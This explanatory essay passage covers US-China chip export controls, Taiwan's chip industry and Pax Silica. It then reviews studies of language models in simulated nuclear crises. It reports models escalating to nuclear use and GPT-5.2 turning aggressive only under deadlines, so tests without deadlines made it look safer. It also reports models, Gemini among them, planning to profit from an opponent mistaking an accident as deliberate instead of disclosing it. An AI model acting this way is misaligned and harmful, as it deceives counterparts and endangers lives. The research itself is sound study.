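China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Some people call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because both China and the United States would lose so much if a war stopped it. Pham and Scholten think the protection comes from the network of suppliers that TSMC depends on. If China captured the factories, it would still need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals to run them. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

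Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, worried more that China might try to seize Taiwan's chip industry. China then relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, which he compared to Japan's need for oil. He also quoted a prominent Chinese economist who wanted China to seize Taiwan's chip factories if Washington ever imposed sanctions as severe as those on Russia. But an invasion could destroy the factories, and Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) describes them as a weak incentive to invade.

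Taiwan's chip factories may be a weaker reason for China not to invade than they were in 2022. American rules have since stopped China from buying the best AI chips, so it would lose less if TSMC stopped making them. American developers would lose their main source of new chips, while Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could keep using Chinese factories. The United States would start with about five times as much computing power as China and would probably stay ahead for some time. Still, a Chinese government that feared a permanent American lead might see some advantage in a long halt to TSMC's production.

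The loss of other trade is probably a stronger restraint. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut first-year output by about 40% in Taiwan, 17% in China and 7% in the United States. Columbia SIPA (2023) modelled several ways a US-China crisis could escalate, and output and bilateral trade fell in all of them. It projected that some of these shocks would be extreme at first and then ease, so a leader who thought mainly about the long run might discount them. The uneven losses could also lead American leaders to expect China to back down because it had more to lose, and to underestimate how much China cared about Taiwan.

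### The dispute over export controls

The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China in October 2022. Supporters argue that the controls slow China's progress in AI and so make it less threatening. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the main chip suppliers are all in the United States or places friendly to it. It concludes that smuggling has been fairly small and that Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away.

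Others see chips as a way to deter an attack on Taiwan. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, argues that military strength alone may no longer be enough and that the United States needs a more deliberate strategy of economic deterrence. He asks whether Washington and its partners should restrict chip exports further. But a government can't threaten a ban it has already imposed, and Pham and Scholten argue that each peacetime restriction leaves China with less to lose from a war and more reason to build its own industry.

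*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a summary of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls greatly affected Soviet technology. That precedent may not apply to AI, because so much of the chip supply chain now depends on a few companies in friendly countries.

Both camps could be right about the effects they describe and still disagree about policy. A slower China gives American leaders less reason to fear that it will overtake them. But the United States is ahead, so China is the country more likely to fear permanent subjection, and controls make that fear worse. Pham and Scholten accept that someone who thinks the danger of war lies mostly in the next few years might reasonably prefer to hold China back now. They expect the danger to last much longer, so they give more weight to keeping China dependent.

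In August 2022 Copeland urged Washington to reassure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the machines to make them. The controls came two months later, and China has not attacked Taiwan, which is rough evidence against the simplest version of his theory. However, China could still hope for advanced chips, because it could smuggle some, rent others abroad and develop its own. It was also less desperate than Japan, whose navy could not have operated for long without imported oil.

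### Restrictions and truces since 2025

China answered American pressure with restrictions of its own. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter chip controls. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it required licences for exports of seven rare earths, and in October it extended the controls to others. The Business Times reports that this helped make Washington back down.

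Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China paused its October controls and later suspended the 2024 ban. In return, the United States halved one of its tariffs and rolled back an expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). The two governments described parts of the deal differently. The White House said that general export licences would in effect remove the April controls, but Semafor had reported that China was keeping them. A year later, American officials still complained that China had not fully kept its promises on minerals.

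The United States has alternately loosened and tightened its technology controls on China. The Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case in January 2026. By June it had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. On 16 November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

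Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

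China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January. The wider truce, which covers tariffs and rare earths, runs until 10 January. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

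Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained both governments. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. This is roughly how trade is supposed to restrain governments, though only on the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. By Copeland's reasoning, the short extensions are a bad sign, because a truce renewed for two months at a time gives neither government much confidence in next year's supplies, so each has a reason to become less dependent.

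### Pax Silica

The United States is working with its partners to become less dependent. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. By September 2026, 24 countries had signed its declaration, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The declaration does not appear to be legally binding, and Taiwan takes part without having signed it.

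Among the members, Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Britain and Israel have particular skills in chip design, according to Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined around the time of a June summit. The group's own money is modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, but that it is unclear how they will finance a proposed $250 million fund. By comparison, the AI industry's yearly investment is approaching $750 billion, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026).

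The arrangement could tie allies together, because each supplies something the others lack. It also gives the United States more ways to put pressure on them. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines under American pressure, and some US senators want to force them to match American rules. The United States can also use access to AI models as pressure. In 2026 a US government letter required a licence to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). British customers, like Chinese ones, would then have needed Washington's permission. That would give Britain a reason to build or buy alternatives, though it wouldn't lead to war with the United States.

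Pax Silica also deepens the division between the blocs. *The Chip Enclosure* (Vargas, 2026) describes it as a way of walling China off. If its members stopped needing Chinese minerals, China could no longer use those minerals to extract concessions, which might make trade disputes less common. But the United States and its allies would also lose less from a complete break. If China became self-sufficient in chips as well, the bargaining range in the earlier example would shrink from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6.

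Pham and Scholten favour spreading production among allies, as TSMC is doing with its factories in Arizona, but oppose trying to rebuild the whole supply chain inside the United States. A self-sufficient America would have less reason to defend Taiwan, and China might recognise this. They also want Washington to limit its controls to technology with direct military uses, set expiry dates and tell China what it must do to have the controls lifted. The military-use limit would be hard to apply to AI chips, which also have civilian uses.

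## AI systems in crisis decisions

The prospect of lost trade or ruined cities restrains a government deciding whether to start a war much more than one that believes the war has already begun. Rivals who both want peace can reach that point by mistake, which strategists call inadvertent escalation. Defence ministries are exploring the use of AI to interpret warnings and suggest responses, which could make such mistakes rarer or more dangerous.

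### How rivals escalate by mistake

The simplest mistake is a false alarm. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and dismissed the warning within minutes. In September 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

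A weapon or an AI agent may also do something its owner did not intend. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. British leaders had no reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but Chinese leaders might be less sure it was an accident if American software sank a Chinese ship. The AI agent intrusions of 2026 showed that software can attack targets nobody assigned to it.

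Victims can also blame the wrong party. In February 1998 intruders broke into American military computers while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues that pointed to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence.

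Investigators can usually correct such errors if they have time, but a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. Suppose a warning sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On a quiet day, when leaders put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000, an alarm would raise their estimate only to about 1%. In a crisis, when they put the chance at 5%, the same alarm would raise it to 98%. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality showed nothing, their estimate would fall to 34%, and a third silent sensor would bring it below 1%.

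In the earlier example of a nuclear crisis, a government struck first if it put the chance of a rival attack above 60%. That threshold fell to 20% if AI enabled the government to destroy more of the rival's forces. After an alarm, a government with the 60% threshold could hold back once one other sensor had detected no attack. With the 20% threshold, it would need the same result from two other sensors, and might not have time to check both.

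### Language models in command

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the early experiments on how language models behave in a crisis. The researchers ran five models through three scenarios, ten times per scenario. In each run, copies of a single model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario with no conflict, and all built up their countries' armed forces.

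GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. About 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario were nuclear, which came to more than one per run because eight countries were each taking several actions a day. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Companies would not normally offer such a model to the public, but its higher rate suggests that much of the other models' restraint may come from training that someone with access to the weights could undo.

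Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 moves, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The move did not have to match the announcement.

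In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the rung for limited nuclear use or a higher one. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher rungs are threats against cities, so the figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the rules sometimes moved a nuclear-level action one to three rungs above the one the player chose. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

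Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more when games had a deadline. Without one, it usually stayed below the nuclear threshold and lost every game against the other models. When it knew the game would end on a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

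### The same model in different experiments

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models for about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. Each question about escalation described a crisis and asked what a particular nuclear power should do. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

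*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in a board game. The player had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in most runs, whatever the situation. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results depended heavily on the study design.

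| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about how a nuclear power should respond to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | Reached limited nuclear use or a higher rung in one game of six |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game of 12 to 20 turns | Did so in all eight games |
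| Touchent | One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap between his results and the first study's. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear, nearly half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. Even if a model rarely recommends a nuclear strike in any single answer, the total risk can therefore be high when a government consults it throughout a long crisis.

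The rest of the gap probably comes from the incentives in Payne's game, which made escalation to some extent a good strategy for the models. The side that made the more aggressive move on a given turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

Small changes in wording can also matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game and did not need to launch, it still launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write the analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding one to write it in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Touchent did not test Chinese, so the study can't show whether American and Chinese officials would get different advice from the same model.

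A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias.

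### People and models in the same crisis

Only a comparison with people can show whether the models are unusually aggressive. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional confrontation near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. In the second half of the exercise, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of the Chinese crews. The researchers then had three GPT models simulate teams of experts in the same crisis.

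GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was avoiding escalation.

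The simulated experts were also poor substitutes for real ones. They hardly ever argued, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that rehearsed a crisis with such a model might miss objections that a stubborn official would raise.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of American students in four exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choices would have produced (17% to 33%, since each decision offered three to six options). The models chose harsher actions in the second round but justified them mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, so an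 official who read only the justifications might not notice the change.

Neither study shows that models are generally more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, and the students in the newer study were not experienced officials. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and Payne did not have people play his game.

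### What a game can and cannot show

A model faces no real losses in a simulated crisis and has nothing to regret afterwards. Human players don't face real losses either, but they come to the simulation with feelings about nuclear war. Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid war in 1962, and that a model may have all the written knowledge about that fear without having anything that works like it.

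The rules of a war game can produce results that seem to reflect the dispositions of the models playing it. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches, and nuclear launches decided 85% of them. Ricci does not treat this as a failure of deterrence. Launches were secret and took effect at the end of the turn, so neither player could see an attack coming and respond before it landed, and a player who launched alone won outright. Real nuclear powers have second-strike capability, which removes most of the reward for launching first.

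*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that models playing a game cooperated more when the instructions used moral language, even though the payoffs had not changed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates the dispute over Greenland, warns that its results describe a model given a certain role rather than any real state. The results therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast of what Washington or Copenhagen would do.

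Simulations are better at exposing a model's weaknesses than at predicting wars. Payne's games show that GPT-5.2 could abandon its restraint under a deadline, which is enough to justify testing any AI military adviser in simulated crises with deadlines. They don't show how often GPT-5.2 would do so in a real crisis. History is also a poor benchmark because, although no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, few have faced a choice as stark as the ones Payne gave his models.

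### Exercises about a race to superintelligence

Most of these simulations treat AI as an adviser in a familiar kind of military crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, players run governments and AI companies that compete over AI itself as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from overseeing 43 games. They found that AI races tended to destabilise the game world. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these came under strain, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

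This fits the theory of commitment problems well, but the fit may partly reflect how the game was designed and reported. The designers wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and explore possible futures, so they had reason to make those risks prominent. The lessons also come from the people who ran the games, who may remember the most dramatic games best.

Designers have just as much influence over war games like those Abecassis described, because they decide how often sabotage of an AI project succeeds. In the earlier example, a project was worth starting unless sabotage succeeded more than 90% of the time. A designer who set the success rate at 95% instead of 40% could turn a race into a standoff, even if the players' goals and reasoning stayed the same. Designers could learn more by running the same exercise at several success rates and publishing how the players' choices changed.

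### Could AI calm a crisis?

AI could help leaders avoid mistakes. It might compare readings from many sensors within seconds, leaving leaders more of the ten minutes to think. It might also recognize that an intrusion resembled the work of a criminal group rather than a foreign army. But nobody has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test a warning system on invented ones. That would make it hard to check whether the system's confidence would be justified in a real attack.

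Software also doesn't panic or get tired, which some people regard as an advantage in a crisis. The experiments give this idea mixed support. In one of Payne's games, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognised the same kind of spiral and escalated anyway. When Claude Sonnet was already winning Touchent's game in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The reasoning may not have caused the decision, but the pattern doesn't suggest that calculating without moral concerns makes a model more careful.

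The evidence is somewhat more encouraging on finding settlements. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions and let the models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. A negotiator might use such a proposal to get past a choice between signing and refusing. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, groups of British people discussing divisive policies preferred statements of common ground drafted by an AI system to those written by human mediators. But the participants had less reason to bluff than rival governments do, and a better draft would not make either side's promises more believable.

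Two cautious systems might also keep the peace between them. When GPT-5.2 played both sides in one of Payne's open-ended scenarios, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. But when GPT-5.2 played as cautiously against more aggressive models, it lost. If two rival governments believed real crises worked like that, each would have a reason to choose a more aggressive adviser, even though both would be safer with cautious ones.

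### Safeguards for a crisis

These findings support keeping decisions about nuclear weapons with people. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised this in some form, including the United States and China, whose leaders made a joint statement in 2024. AI can still shape the decision despite such a promise. Rivera and colleagues warn that busy officials may come to approve a model's recommendations with little thought, in which case the model would in practice be making the decision.

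People may also pay too little attention to a system's weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues told some of their expert teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was less accurate, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither change detectably affected the teams' recommendations. Officials would probably do better with fixed rules, such as a ban on automatic fire by any weapon that has not met a set accuracy standard, than with a general instruction to use their judgement.

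Human control does little good if people don't have time to use it. Governments could refuse to retaliate based on only one type of sensor. The United States already uses both satellites and radar to confirm a missile attack. Waiting is also safer for a country whose forces can survive a first strike. Leaders might still be tempted to cut the checks short if a rival has faster software, so a promise to keep people in the decision would be more useful if both sides also promised to give those people enough time.

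Governments should also decide before a crisis how they will report accidents. Payne let his models reveal that a move had been accidental, but some of them instead reasoned about how to profit from the opponent's belief that it was deliberate. In one game, Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A real government might get similar advice from an AI system just when it needed to tell its rival the truth. This is another reason for the new US-China incident channel to include a duty to report.

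Before using a model as a crisis adviser, a government should test it repeatedly, in several languages, and with and without deadlines. If a model recommends a nuclear option in 20% of its answers to a question, an official who asks once has the same chance of receiving that advice, but the chance that at least three of five independent answers recommend it is only about 6%. Even unanimous answers would not prove a model safe. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

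A state cannot easily reassure a rival about an AI system used in crisis decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method yet exists for verifying that a model will not make catastrophic decisions in military use. The United States and China could still exchange testing procedures and examples of their models' failures, which would reveal less than handing over the models. Neither could be certain that the other's military was using the version it had tested, so both would still need enough time to check a warning for themselves.
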